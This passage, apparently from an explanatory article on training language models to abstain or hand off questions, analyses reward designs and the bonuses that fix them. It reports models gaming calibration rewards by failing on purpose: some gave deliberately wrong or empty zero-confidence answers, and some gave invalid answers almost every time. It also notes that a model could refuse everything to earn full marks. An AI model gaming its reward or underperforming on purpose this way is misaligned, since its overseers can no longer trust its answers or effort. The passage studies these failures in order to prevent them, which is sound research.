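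A model can choose to solve about the right share of questions and still decide poorly which ones to solve. One supervised model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. The model trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

Fixed labels worked here partly because the reward didn't train the model to solve problems. When the researchers retested the models after reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels changed, and sampling luck alone would have changed about 5.4%. Methods that also improve the model's answers can't rely on the labels staying this stable.

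The decisions are also useful in practice. When Qwen3-4B handed difficult mathematics questions to a 235-billion-parameter model, combined accuracy was 80%, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 72% when it handed over the same number of questions at random.

### Failing on purpose

If a program rewards a model only for a low Brier score, the model can make perfect forecasts by giving answers that it knows are wrong and stating a probability of q = 0. Each of these answers gets a reward of 0, the highest possible, while an honest attempt at p = 0.7 has an expected reward of −0.21.

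Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with no confidence. When they applied the training only to the part of the response that assesses the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

A large enough bonus for right answers removes the incentive to fail. With a bonus of λ, an honest forecast has an expected reward of

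λp − p(1 − p).

The slope of the expected reward is λ − 1 + 2p, where p is the chance of being right, and it is never negative if λ is at least 1. With λ = 1, the expected reward is p², so it always rises with p. With λ = 0.5, an honest attempt at p = 0.3 earns −0.06 on average, so the model would do better to fail on purpose and earn 0.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is riskier because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. It penalises a forecast by −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus is large enough to remove the incentive to fail on purpose at every p. With a bonus of 1, failing on purpose earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever p is below about 0.65.

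They tested this in a game where the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score didn't lead the model to do this, and its accuracy was 59.5%, so a reward that permits this strategy doesn't always produce it.

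| Reward | Honest attempt at p = 0.3 | Deliberately wrong answer | Does failing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 for a right answer, with Brier score | −0.06 | 0 | yes |
| 1 for a right answer, with logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 | yes |
| 1 for a right answer, with Brier score | 0.09 | 0 | no |
| Stated threshold of one half | −0.40 | −1 | no |

With the stated threshold, the model should refuse at p = 0.3 and earn 0, and a deliberate error would only lose points.

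Limiting how extreme the forecasts can be also makes the logarithmic score safe. Wu and colleagues tested restricting q to between ε and 1 − ε, for some small ε. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, their reward is the logarithmic score plus a bonus for success of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is exactly large enough that failing never earns a higher reward than succeeding.

Rewards based on estimated success need a different safeguard. In KARL, eight refusals earn 8 points in total, while seven right answers and one error earn only 6. GRPO doesn't maximise this total, because it only compares responses within a group, but an algorithm that did would learn to refuse everything. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues' fixed labels prevent this, because failures during training can't change them. If the researchers updated the labels as the model learned, the model could earn full marks by failing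 every problem and always asking for help.
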